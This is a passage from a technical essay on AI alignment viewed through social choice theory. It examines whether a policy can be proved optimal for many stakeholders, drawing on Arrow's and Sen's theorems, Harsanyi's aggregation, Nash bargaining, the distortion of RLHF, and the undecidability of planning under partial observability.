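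The conclusion from Arrow's theorem is too strong, because the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat voters equally. In the example above, the Borda count violates independence. Developers may be using such a rule without having chosen it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the standard training method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count.

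Mishra is right that different rules for combining rankings can produce different models. He recommends that developers publish the rule they use. Publishing it would be essential for a proof of optimality, because nobody could tell what the proof meant without knowing the rule.

Mishra's conclusion from Sen's theorem also goes too far. The theorem shows only that rights and unanimity conflict for some combinations of rankings, and the people rating a model may not have such rankings. If the two men in Sen's example cared only about what they read themselves, the lewd man could have the book and neither would object. So the theorem doesn't establish his claim that a model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

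Mishra's example doesn't produce the conflict. Two raters consider three statements that a model could make about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). The first rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the second rater decide both 1 versus 3 and 2 versus 3, so statement 2 wins without violating anyone's rights or any unanimous preference. A contradiction requires the first rater to decide between 1 and 2, and the second between 2 and 3. Their rights then rule out 2 and 3, and their shared preference for 3 over 1 rules out 1. But it is hard to see why either rater should have a private right over a public model's statements about a party.

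Mishra suggests building models for specific groups of users instead. That helps only if the members of each group agree, since Arrow's theorem applies even to two people choosing among three options. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems for people who disagree, but warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might conflict. Sometimes separate systems aren't possible, because something shared, such as a power grid, can't follow a different policy for each person.

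Nobody needs these theorems to rule out a policy that is best for each person at once, since people's different favorites already do that.

### Ways around the theorems

According to Conitzer and colleagues, a rule that uses only rankings must relax independence to avoid giving some people dictatorial or veto power. Relaxing independence avoids Arrow's result, but it makes optimality depend on losing options. In the example with 23 voters, A comes last in the Borda count and C wins. Without A, B would beat C by 13 votes to 10. A developer could therefore change which policy is provably optimal by adding or removing a losing one.

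Another reply is that a system for Ana, Ben and Chen has to handle only one set of rankings, not every possible set. The economist Ian Little made a similar objection to Arrow in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new collective ranking, but it doesn't have to be related to the old one in any particular way. Independence compares the results for different sets of rankings, so it places no constraint on a system that handles only one.

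This reply also avoids Arrow's theorem, but it gives designers little reason to choose one collective ranking over another. Ana, Ben and Chen disagree about every pair of policies, so any order of A, B and C satisfies unanimity. Suppose the designers add the mild requirement that comparisons with the same number of people on each side must come out the same way. All three comparisons are two to one. Following the majority each time produces a cycle, and going against it each time produces the reverse cycle. The only other possibility is a three-way tie.

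Designers also have practical reasons to want a rule that works for many sets of rankings. They often have to choose the rule before they know what people want, which was Arrow's reason, and preferences may change after the system is in use. And if designers ask people for their rankings, people can still gain by misreporting them.

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem do not apply to some groups' preferences. Suppose three people share an office, and each has a favorite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Majority votes between temperatures then never form a cycle, and the system can choose the middle person's favorite without giving anyone a reason to lie.

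Ana, Ben and Chen's rankings are not single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but here each policy is somebody's last choice. If Chen ranked the policies C, B, A instead, B could be in the middle, and it would beat both A and C by two votes to one. A proof that relies on single-peaked preferences therefore needs evidence that people have them. That evidence may be easy to find for a thermostat, but policies for a whole economy differ in many ways at once, so people are unlikely to all see them as points on a single line.

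Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, respond to Arrow's theorem by not requiring a complete ranking. They call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never go against the comparisons on which society generally agrees. If that means unanimous agreement, the comparisons can't form a cycle, they satisfy independence, and nobody is a dictator. But they give the system no guidance where people disagree. In the running example, it may choose A, B or C, as it could under Pareto optimality. Korinek and Balwit accept this limitation, expect larger groups to agree on less, and leave the remaining conflicts to political institutions.

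One suggestion for getting more guidance is to accept near-universal agreement, for example that saving lives is good. But this can bring the cycles back. Suppose ten policies are arranged in a circle, and ten people each rank them in order around it, starting at different policies. Every policy then loses to the one before it by nine votes to one. With more people and policies, the majorities in a cycle can be even larger, for the same reason that more comparisons allow smaller probabilities in Eckersley's second theorem. A proof would have to assume that real people never disagree in such a regular pattern, which may be true.

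Korinek and Balwit also point to rights as a common way for societies to record what they agree on. But Sen's theorem shows that two rights and a unanimous preference can together rule out every option. Designers can avoid this by deciding in advance whether rights or unanimous preferences take priority. If rights do, the lewd man in Sen's example gets the novel, and the system can't also promise Pareto optimality.

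Of the replies to Arrow's theorem, using more information than rankings preserves the most of the original claim. Arrow excluded measured utilities because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If it does make sense, adding utilities satisfies all five conditions, once we restate independence in terms of utilities. Totals can't form a cycle, the comparison between A and B depends only on the utilities of those two policies, and nobody is a dictator. Grades such as "good" and "poor" can also avoid Arrow's result, provided everyone means the same thing by them.

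Using numbers requires the common scale that rankings were supposed to make unnecessary, and it doesn't solve the other two problems. Gibbard's version of the theorem on misreporting also covers rules that ask for numbers, which is why Ben could gain earlier by claiming that policy B was worth 12 to him. Sen's conflict remains too, because it depends only on which option each man prefers, not on how strongly.

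## Combining measured utilities

Rankings leave out how much people gain or lose. Suppose designers have measured this too, so that the utilities of Ana, Ben and Chen are correct and a point is worth the same to each of them. Three well-known rules then score the policies as follows:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chen | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 90 |
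| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 100 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 120 |

The sum, which utilitarians favor, is highest under A. The minimum, which the philosopher John Rawls made prominent, is highest under B, where the worst-off person does better than under A or C. The product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, is highest under C. It multiplies people's gains over a fallback point, which is what each person gets if they reach no agreement. In the table, every fallback point is zero.

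A proof that a policy is optimal under one of these rules would mean more if there were a strong independent argument for that rule.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for adding utilities in the 1950s. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed list of people and a set of lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. A ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory if we can score the outcomes so that lotteries with higher average scores always rank higher. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

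- Individual rankings: each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
- Collective ranking: the ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys it too.
- Pareto: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also finds it better, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the collective ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

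1. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone finds them equally good, so they are equally good overall. The collective score therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities, such as (10, 1, 9).
2. Because the collective ranking obeys expected utility theory, the score of a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between their scores. Other odds work the same way.
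3. This is possible only if the score rises at a constant rate. An extra point for Ben must add the same amount whether he has 1 or 9, and whatever the others have. So the score is a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant.
4. An extra point for one person that costs nobody else anything must raise the score, so every weight is positive.

The minimum and the product each break one of the premises. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a medicine, and there is only one dose, worth 10 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. The alternative is to give both a weak substitute, worth 1 to each. Both prefer a coin toss for the dose, worth 5 on average, to the substitute. If a system scores each outcome by its minimum utility and then averages the scores, the toss scores 0 and the substitute 1, so the system chooses the option that both like less. If it averages each person's utility first and then takes the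 minimum, the toss scores 5 even though both its possible outcomes score 0, so the collective ranking violates expected utility theory. The product has the same problem.

Defenders of these rules can reject a premise. Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether a ranking of what is better overall must obey expected utility theory. In the medicine example, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the dose to Ana, even though one patient goes without either way. People who think equality matters in itself can reject the Pareto premise for lotteries, because a gamble that everyone likes may be certain to leave people unequal.

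Accepting all three premises doesn't rule out A, B or C, because the theorem doesn't fix the weights. If Ana and Chen each have a weight of 1, A wins when Ben's weight is below 2, C wins when it is between 2 and 4, and B wins when it is above 4. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's argument establishes at most this weighted form of utilitarianism. Other theorists have made the weights equal by adding a condition that it must not matter which person gets which utility. But swapping Ana's utilities with Ben's makes sense only if their scales already match.

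Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an observer who must choose with an equal chance of turning out to be each person affected. For this observer, A has an average utility of about 6.7, against 4.7 for B and 5.7 for C. Rawls thought that someone choosing in similar ignorance would choose the option with the best worst case, which is B. Averaging over these equal chances also requires everyone's utilities to be on a common scale.

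AI researchers still rely on the theorem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it to justify judging AI models by weighted sums of people's utilities. They also let designers set a minimum utility for each person, and prove that this works like giving that person extra weight. For example, suppose Ben must get at least 3 on average and the system may choose at random. The highest possible total is then 18, from following A a third of the time and C otherwise. That mixture is also optimal without the minimum if Ben's weight is 2.

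Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on 2,387 people's preferences between answers from language models. Maximizing total utility left some people worse off than if a model had chosen answers at random. Utility floors limited the harm to these people but lowered average utility. The paper does not address who should set the weights and floors, which it describes as a governance question.

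### Gambles and well-being

Harsanyi's utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles. Amartya Sen objected that such numbers may not measure how well people's lives go, and John Weymark later formalized the objection.

Chen's score of 9 for policy A comes from the odds at which Chen would swap A for a gamble between C and B. A may be nearly as good for Chen as C, or it may be only slightly better than B if Chen hates taking risks. If Chen's well-being is 10 under C, 5 under A and 4 under B, a sufficiently cautious Chen could still make the same choices between gambles. But total well-being would then be 16 under A and 17 under C, so C would be the best policy.

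Harsanyi replied that he couldn't see what anyone would gain by using these utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare. Sen thought people could also judge the size of a gain by introspection. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so he made a vague term precise in one reasonable way rather than confusing his measure with some other precise quantity. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse based another defense on measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it settles the matter in Harsanyi's favor.

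Greaves's defense suits a formal proof, which needs an exact definition of utility anyway, but an exact definition can still be a poor choice. If Chen's 9 mostly reflects a dislike of gambling, and neither A nor C involves a gamble, it is hard to see why that dislike should decide between them.

### Comparing one person with another

Even a perfect measure of each person's well-being wouldn't show how Ben's scale relates to Ana's. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 3 leaves his preferences unchanged, including his preferences between gambles. So does adding 4 to each of them. But these changes can alter which policy is optimal. In the table, Ben's fallback point changes along with his utilities:

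| Change to Ben's utilities | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Multiplied by 3 | C | B | C |
| Multiplied by 5 | B | A | C |
| Increased by 4 | A | A | C |

Adding 4 doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, because every policy's total rises by the same amount. Maximizing the sum requires comparing only gains and losses, such as whether a move from A to B helps Ben more than it hurts Ana. Maximizing the minimum requires comparing levels, such as whether Ben is worse off under A than Chen is under B.

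People make rough comparisons of both kinds every day. In 1970 Sen proposed a way to use them, which he called partial comparability. His example was the emperor Nero, who is said to have burned Rome. We can be confident that the Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to convert their utility into his. Sen suggested accepting a comparison of totals only if it holds for every conversion rate in a range of possible rates.

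Suppose we know only that one of Ben's points is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of Ana's or Chen's. A has the highest total at every rate in this range, so a developer could prove that A is optimal without knowing the exact rate. If the range is from 1 to 3, C always beats B, but whether A beats C depends on the rate. The developer could then rule out B without deciding between A and C. Sen's range of conversion rates works like the formula's set of world models.

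Methods that infer utilities from choices also put different people's utilities on a common scale, even when nobody has discussed how to convert between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. Under their model, someone who picks one answer over another 95 percent of the time has a utility difference about three times as large as someone who picks it 73 percent of the time. If the more consistent person is just more decisive and doesn't have a larger difference in utility, adding up these utilities gives that person too much influence.

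### Fallback points

The Nash product avoids the problem of conversion rates, because multiplying Ben's gains by 5 multiplies every policy's score by 5 and leaves the ranking unchanged. In 1950, Nash proved that it is the only rule for bargaining between two people that meets four conditions: it chooses a Pareto optimal outcome, treats the two alike when their positions are symmetrical, ignores changes of scale, and keeps its choice when other options are removed.

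Nash assumed that the bargainers could agree on lotteries. If Ana, Ben and Chen can do so, a coin toss between A and C gives them expected utilities of 6.5, 2.5 and 9.5. The product is about 154, compared with 120 for C, so C is optimal by this rule only if the system can't choose at random.

The rule's choice also depends on the fallback points. If Ana's fallback rises from 0 to 2, her gains become 8 from A, 3 from B and 1 from C. The products are then 72, 60 and 40, so A wins and Ana gets 10 instead of 3. If Ana's fallback stays at 0 but Ben's is 2.5, he would refuse A, and B beats C by 50 to 45.

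People with better alternatives therefore get more. This plausibly describes bargaining, since Ana can walk away if she doesn't like the deal, but it is less plausible as a way to serve people well. Ana might have a better alternative because she is rich or has threatened the others.

Fallback points are also hard to establish. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. Without an agreement, they may race to build competing systems, and nobody can observe in advance how the race would turn out for either side. Critch points out that each party has a reason to exaggerate how good its fallback is. In the running example, Ana gains 7 points if she convinces the others that her fallback is 2 when it is 0. The bargaining solver in the Open Agency Architecture would face the same problem if it used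 this rule.

### Normalizing utilities and measuring volumes

Designers could instead rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. The totals are then 1.83 for A, 1.29 for B and 1.75 for C, whatever scale Ben originally used. But this gives someone with a trivial preference as much influence as someone whose home is at stake.

It also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the designers add a policy D worth (0, 1, 4), which is no better than A, B or C for anyone. Ana's scale now starts at 0 instead of 3, so C scores 0.3 for her rather than 0. C's total rises to 2.05 and overtakes A's, which stays at 1.83.

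In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid the need for a common scale in a different way. A person's behavior can't reveal the scale of their utilities, because doubling them all leaves the person's best policy unchanged. They therefore keep only each person's ranking of policies. An AI system has far too many possible policies to list, so for any given policy, they measure how much of the space of policies a person ranks below it.

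Each policy is a point in that space, and its coordinates are how often it leads the system to take each action in each situation. Together, all the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. Ana's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume that contains policies she likes no better than that one.

Suppose the system can divide its time between A, B and C in any proportions. The possible divisions form a triangle, with A, B and C at the corners. An equal division gives Ana an average utility of 6, and she likes it at least as much as the divisions in 54 percent of the triangle's area. The figure for both Ben and Chen is about 45 percent. Giving about 30 percent of the time to A, 32 percent to B and 38 percent to C raises the lowest of the three figures to about 48 percent, which is close to the highest possible.

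Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, however many people there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the policy at the shape's center of mass. Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume on each side. The policies that a person likes no better than the central one fill one side of such a cut, so they make up at least 1/*e* of the total.

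The same method can protect minorities through a version of a rule called the proportional veto core, which lets any group of people block a share of the policies equal to the group's share of the population. Alamdari and colleagues show that some policy always remains unblocked, up to a small margin, and that a computer can find one efficiently if it can estimate volumes.

Researchers tested several rules in a simulation where an AI system monitors five warehouses and can visit only one at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Maximizing total utility almost ignored one of them. Maximizing the lowest volume score produced much more equal results, with a Gini index (a standard measure of inequality) of 0.02 against 0.44. But the simulation drew the scale of each person's losses at random, and the researchers measured inequality after normalizing the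 utilities. If one person really had far more at stake, giving that person more influence might be right.

Volumes also depend on how engineers describe the system's actions. Suppose they list two ways of carrying out A that affect everyone identically. The space of policies then contains more mixtures that are mostly A, which Ben dislikes, so his score for C rises from 75 to 94 percent. Among the three original policies, the highest total score shifts from A to C, although nothing has changed for Ana, Ben or Chen. The method avoids comparing different people's utilities, but someone has to choose how to describe the actions.

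### When stakeholders disagree about facts

So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Harsanyi's theorem relies on this assumption, and Critch shows that fixed weights can fail when people's beliefs differ.

In his example, a robot will see a cake and decide how to divide it between two people like Ana and Ben. A whole cake is worth 30 to either person, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Ana thinks the cake has a 90 percent chance of looking red to the robot's camera and a 10 percent chance of looking green. Ben thinks the reverse. They could tell the robot to split the cake equally, which gives them 20 each. Or they could tell it to give Ana the whole cake if it looks red and Ben the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 27 from that plan, so both prefer it.

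No robot with fixed weights would choose the plan that both prefer. If Ana's weight is below one-third of the total, the robot gives Ben the whole cake whatever color it sees. If her weight is above two-thirds, it gives Ana the whole cake. Between those values, it shares the cake. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it is indifferent between two of these choices, but at least one person still expects a utility of no more than 20.

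According to Critch's theorem, a Pareto optimal policy must instead calculate each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the system has since observed. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The robot then gives Ana the cake, because 0.9 × 30 is 27 and sharing scores 20.

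The rule follows from evaluating policies before the robot sees anything. A Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Ana gives the red case a probability of 90 percent and Ben gives it 10 percent, so her utility carries nine times as much weight as his in that case. If they had agreed on the probability, it would have multiplied both weights equally, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would have been correct.

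Two independent events of this kind are enough to give Ana almost 99 percent of the weight. Critch compares the system to a device that settles bets, and people who make bad predictions lose influence over it. Mathematically, the system behaves as if either Ana were right about the facts and her utilities were the ones to pursue, or Ben were right and his were. Critch calls this a fiction, since making better predictions about a camera doesn't make someone's interests more important.

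The theorem also assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana learned that Ben had already seen the camera's pictures, she should change her mind instead of betting. People may misstate their beliefs to get better terms. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not specify the initial weights.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Critch treats the plan for the cake as better than sharing because both people prefer it. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin questioned this kind of inference in a paper he wrote in 1997. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people agree on what to do but for different reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

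Mongin argues that an outside observer has to look at the reasons behind a preference before counting it in an option's favor. Suppose Ana and Ben own shops in neighboring towns, and both want a bridge between the towns because each expects it to bring in the other's customers. Both may be rational, but they can't both be right, so an observer can't accept both of their reasons for building it. Greaves cites a related argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

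The cake fits this description. Ana and Ben each expect 27 from the bet, or 54 in total. But one of them will get the whole cake and the other nothing, so the bet produces a total of 30 whatever the true probability of red, while sharing produces 40. The bet looks better to both only because at least one of them is wrong about the camera.

Critch still has a good reason to take such agreements seriously. Nations that can refuse to cooperate will judge an agreement by their own beliefs, and if they refuse, they may end up in an arms race that is worse for everyone. His theorem identifies terms they could accept. Mongin's objection applies to the separate question of whether those terms would serve them well.

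The formula for the claim about stakeholders applies the same world model to everybody's utilities. Suppose the set *M* contains one model with Ana's beliefs and another with Ben's. Sharing the cake is then the best policy in both models, whether their utilities are combined by sum, minimum or product. A developer could therefore prove that sharing serves Ana and Ben optimally, even though both would vote for the bet.

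## Proving that a policy is optimal

Even after the designers have settled who the stakeholders are, what their utilities are and which rule combines them, they must specify which alternatives the policy has to beat. The running example has three, but a real system can have far more. Consider a system that makes ten yes-or-no decisions and receives one of two signals after each of the first nine. By the tenth decision, it may have seen any of 512 sequences of signals. A policy must specify a decision for every possible sequence at every stage, 1,023 in all, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

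A proof of optimality has to cover them all, so it needs an argument that deals with many alternatives at once.

### A certificate for the best lottery

Suppose the designers want to give the worst-off person the highest possible expected utility, and the system may choose at random. Policy B guarantees everyone at least 4. A lottery does better if it selects A with probability 1/72, B with probability 62/72 and C with probability 9/72:

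- Ana expects (1 × 10 + 62 × 5 + 9 × 3)/72 = 347/72.
- Ben expects (1 × 1 + 62 × 5 + 9 × 4)/72 = 347/72.
- Chen expects (1 × 9 + 62 × 4 + 9 × 10)/72 = 347/72.

Each of them therefore expects about 4.82, and no lottery can guarantee all three more. The proof uses the same weights that showed every lottery over A, B and C to be Pareto optimal, which were 19 for Ana, 40 for Ben and 13 for Chen. These weights give every lottery a weighted sum of 347. Dividing by their total, 72, gives every lottery a weighted average of 347/72. For policy A, for example, the average is (19 × 10 + 40 × 1 + 13 × 9)/72. The lowest of three numbers can't be higher than their weighted average, so under any lottery at least one person expects 347/72 or less.

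The weights are a certificate of optimality that anyone can check with a few multiplications, without knowing how the designers found them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that suitable weights exist for any finite list of people and policies. A computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear score within linear limits.

The check assumes that the utilities are accurate and that a point is worth the same to all three people. If each utility could be wrong by half a point, this lottery might guarantee only 4.32 while another guaranteed as much as 5.32. The guarantee also applies only to expected utility before the draw, and Ben still has a 1-in-72 chance of ending up with policy A, which is worth 1 to him. If the designers cared about the worst-off person after the draw, they would choose policy B outright.

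The certificate also covers only mixtures of A, B and C. It would still hold if we added a policy worth (4, 4, 3), whose weighted average of about 3.82 is below 347/72 (about 4.82). It would fail if we added a policy worth 5 to everyone, which has a weighted average of 5 and would guarantee more than the lottery. Extending the certificate to everything a real system could do would require showing that no possible policy has a weighted average above 347/72. The weights reduce a problem about three people to a search for the policy with the highest weighted average, but that search can still be very hard.

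### Optimizing over impacts

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a class of AI models for which the search is easy. Each model repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two recipients for a food donation. The options have known features, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features.

Suppose the features are need and closeness. Ana values a point of need at 3 and a point of closeness at 1, and Ben does the reverse. Two kinds of choice come up equally often. In the first, the needier recipient scores 2 points higher on need and 1 point lower on closeness, so choosing that recipient is worth 5 more to Ana and 1 less to Ben. In the second, the needier recipient scores 1 point higher on need and 2 points lower on closeness, so choosing that recipient is worth 1 more to Ana and 5 less to Ben.

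A model's impact is how much of each feature it delivers on average, compared with tossing a coin. Let α be the first option's features minus the second's, and let *p* be the probability that the model picks the first. The impact is the average of α(*p* − ½) over all the choices the model will face. A model that always picks the needier recipient has an impact of 0.75 on need and −0.75 on closeness. Multiplying these by the values each person places on the features gives the effect on that person, which is a gain of 1.5 for Ana and a loss of 1.5 for Ben.

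The paper's main theorem is that the possible impacts form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. Each point inside it corresponds to a single model, if we ignore parameters that don't affect any choice. In the example, the shape is a parallelogram with one corner for each way of settling the two kinds of choice.

This helps because total utility is a complicated function of a model's parameters but a linear function of its impact, and a linear function is always highest at a corner. The designers can find the right corner by picking the option with the higher total utility for each kind of choice separately. Here the model should pick the needier recipient in the first kind of choice and the closer one in the second. Ana and Ben then gain 1 each, and their total of 2 is the highest that any model of this kind can achieve.

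A model that always leaves some chance of picking either option can approach a corner but never reach it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that multiplying the best model's parameters by ν loses at most a fraction 2*e*^(−ν*m*) of the highest total, where *m* is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. In the example, both gaps are 2, so a factor of 3 keeps the loss below half a percent. If one of the gaps were 0.02, we would need a factor of 300 to get the same guarantee from this bound.

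The designers can add minimum utilities without losing this structure. They might require that nobody do worse than under coin tosses, or that nobody lose more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained. They could also set the minimum as high as any model can achieve, then choose the model with the highest total among those that meet it. In an earlier example, giving Ben a minimum of 3 had the same effect as raising his weight from 1 to 2. By the theorem, the extra weight of 1 is also the amount by which the highest possible total falls for each further point guaranteed to Ben, up to 4.

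Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of human choices. They treated the recorded questions as the ones a model would face, so they could calculate the highest total exactly for their estimated utilities. They then compared it with a strategyproof alternative, a model with the same average effects as answering each question the way a randomly drawn participant would.

| Dataset | Choices between | Total utility lost by the strategyproof model | Average majority margin | Accuracy of the utilities |
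|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Patients | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so it is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they split evenly. The strategyproof model lost more where people were more evenly divided. In theory it can lose almost everything, as it does with Ana and Ben, where following each of them half the time is no better than tossing a coin.

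The last column shows how often the estimated utilities correctly predicted choices that the researchers had held back. For the Moral Machine, a well-known survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, the predictions were right only 60 percent of the time, and the predicted probabilities were less accurate overall than always predicting 50-50. Proving that a model maximizes these utilities would therefore reveal little about what the participants wanted.

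Such errors may come partly from assuming that utility is linear in the features. The researchers tried adding squared features, which clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys. If the utilities with squared features were the true ones, a model built on the linear ones would lose 1.1 percent of total welfare for kidneys and at most 4 percent for the other datasets, so the linear form probably isn't the main problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are only approximate if the features leave out things people care about, and that designers may not know which questions a model will be asked. The proof also covers a narrow set of alternatives, which includes every way of choosing between two recipients but not buying a second van and delivering to both.

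### What comparisons leave out

RLHF, the usual way of training language models on human feedback, relies mostly on comparisons between answers, which don't show how strong a preference is. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a model in their framework faces the same questions in training and in use, RLHF gives it the same impact as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater did. If raters always pick the option they prefer, the trained model in effect follows Ana's or Ben's preference with equal probability and misses the policy that would benefit both.

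Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large such losses can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method guarantees only half of the highest achievable average utility, however many comparisons it collects.

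In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose in the Boltzmann pattern, with a higher β meaning fewer mistakes. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^(−β))/(1 − *e*^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they carry less information about how strong a preference is. When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99 percent of the time, and halving the difference to 0.5 lowers that only to 92 percent.

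The proof uses a population in which comparisons don't show which answer is best. In an example with β = 5, about 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special answer, and the majority picks against it about 62 percent of the time, so the special answer wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.2 and the others have about 0.08, but a developer who sees only 50-50 results can't tell which one is special, even with more comparisons of the same kind.

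Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion. It looks for a policy, possibly a randomized one, that no alternative beats on average in direct comparisons. If Ana, Ben and Chen, whose majority preferences form a cycle, always picked the policy they prefer, the method would choose A, B and C with equal probability. The developer could prove that no policy beats this lottery in direct comparisons, but the lottery's expected total utility is 17, compared with 20 for A.

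RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large, roughly twice the minimum. Its distortion can also grow exponentially with β if developers require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they commonly do. For example, suppose most comparisons involve an excellent answer that the original model almost never gives. The comparisons then measure how each of two weaker answers fares against the excellent one, but provide little information about which of the two is better. Because the trained model has to stay close to the original, it must give one of the weaker answers, and it may give the one that only a tiny minority values.

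*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible bound on distortion to every group of users on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method requires enough data and can give different answers to different users. Achieving the bound for a group that makes up 1 percent of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for one that makes up 10 percent. The distortion approaches 1 for groups whose members share a favorite answer. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

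The benchmark for each group is the best fixed lottery, which gives every member the same chance of receiving each answer. Suppose half the users want one answer, half want another, and each user gets a value of 1 from the right answer and 0 from the wrong one. The best fixed lottery achieves an average of 0.5, while a system that gives each user the right answer achieves 1. In this example, a policy can be correctly proved to be the best fixed lottery even though another policy is twice as good.

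These losses come from how developers collect data. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population if the preferences have a suitable structure. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Planning with incomplete information

Finding the best policy can be impossible even when the designers know everyone's utilities. It is easier when the system can observe everything relevant. Designers can then work backward, finding the best final decision for each possible state of the world, then the best decision before that, and so on. The resulting list of values is a certificate of optimality, because anyone can use it to check state by state that no other decision does better.

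A system that acts among people can't observe everything. In an assistance game, for example, the robot doesn't see what Ana wants. Computer scientists call a decision problem like this a partially observable Markov decision process. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports a theorem by Madani and colleagues that planning under uncertainty is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every such problem correctly, even when the system observes nothing. Partially observable problems are also undecidable when they have no time limit and count later rewards as much as earlier ones.

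Proving that a policy is optimal is difficult because nobody can say in advance how long the best plan might be. Suppose a system can either take a gamble with a 50 percent chance of success or try a plan of any length. A search through longer and longer plans will eventually find one that does better than 50 percent if such a plan exists, but otherwise the search will never end.

Proving that the gamble is optimal requires proving that no better plan exists. If a computer could prove every true claim of this kind and never prove a false one, running it alongside the search would always settle whether a better plan exists, which the theorem rules out. So whatever reliable proof system the designers use, there are worlds in which a policy is optimal but the system contains no proof of it.

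The theorem rules out a method that works for every problem, but many individual problems are easy, as the lottery over A, B and C shows. Designers can also restrict the problem. A deadline makes the number of policies finite, though ten yes-or-no decisions already allowed about 10³⁰⁸ of them. Designers can also consider only policies with little memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) concerns whether such policies can bring the probability of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1. Every positive answer has a short proof, but computer scientists don't expect every negative answer to have one. A proof of optimality must establish a negative answer, that no better policy exists. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that finding even a nearly optimal policy can still be hard.

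### Agreement among many agents

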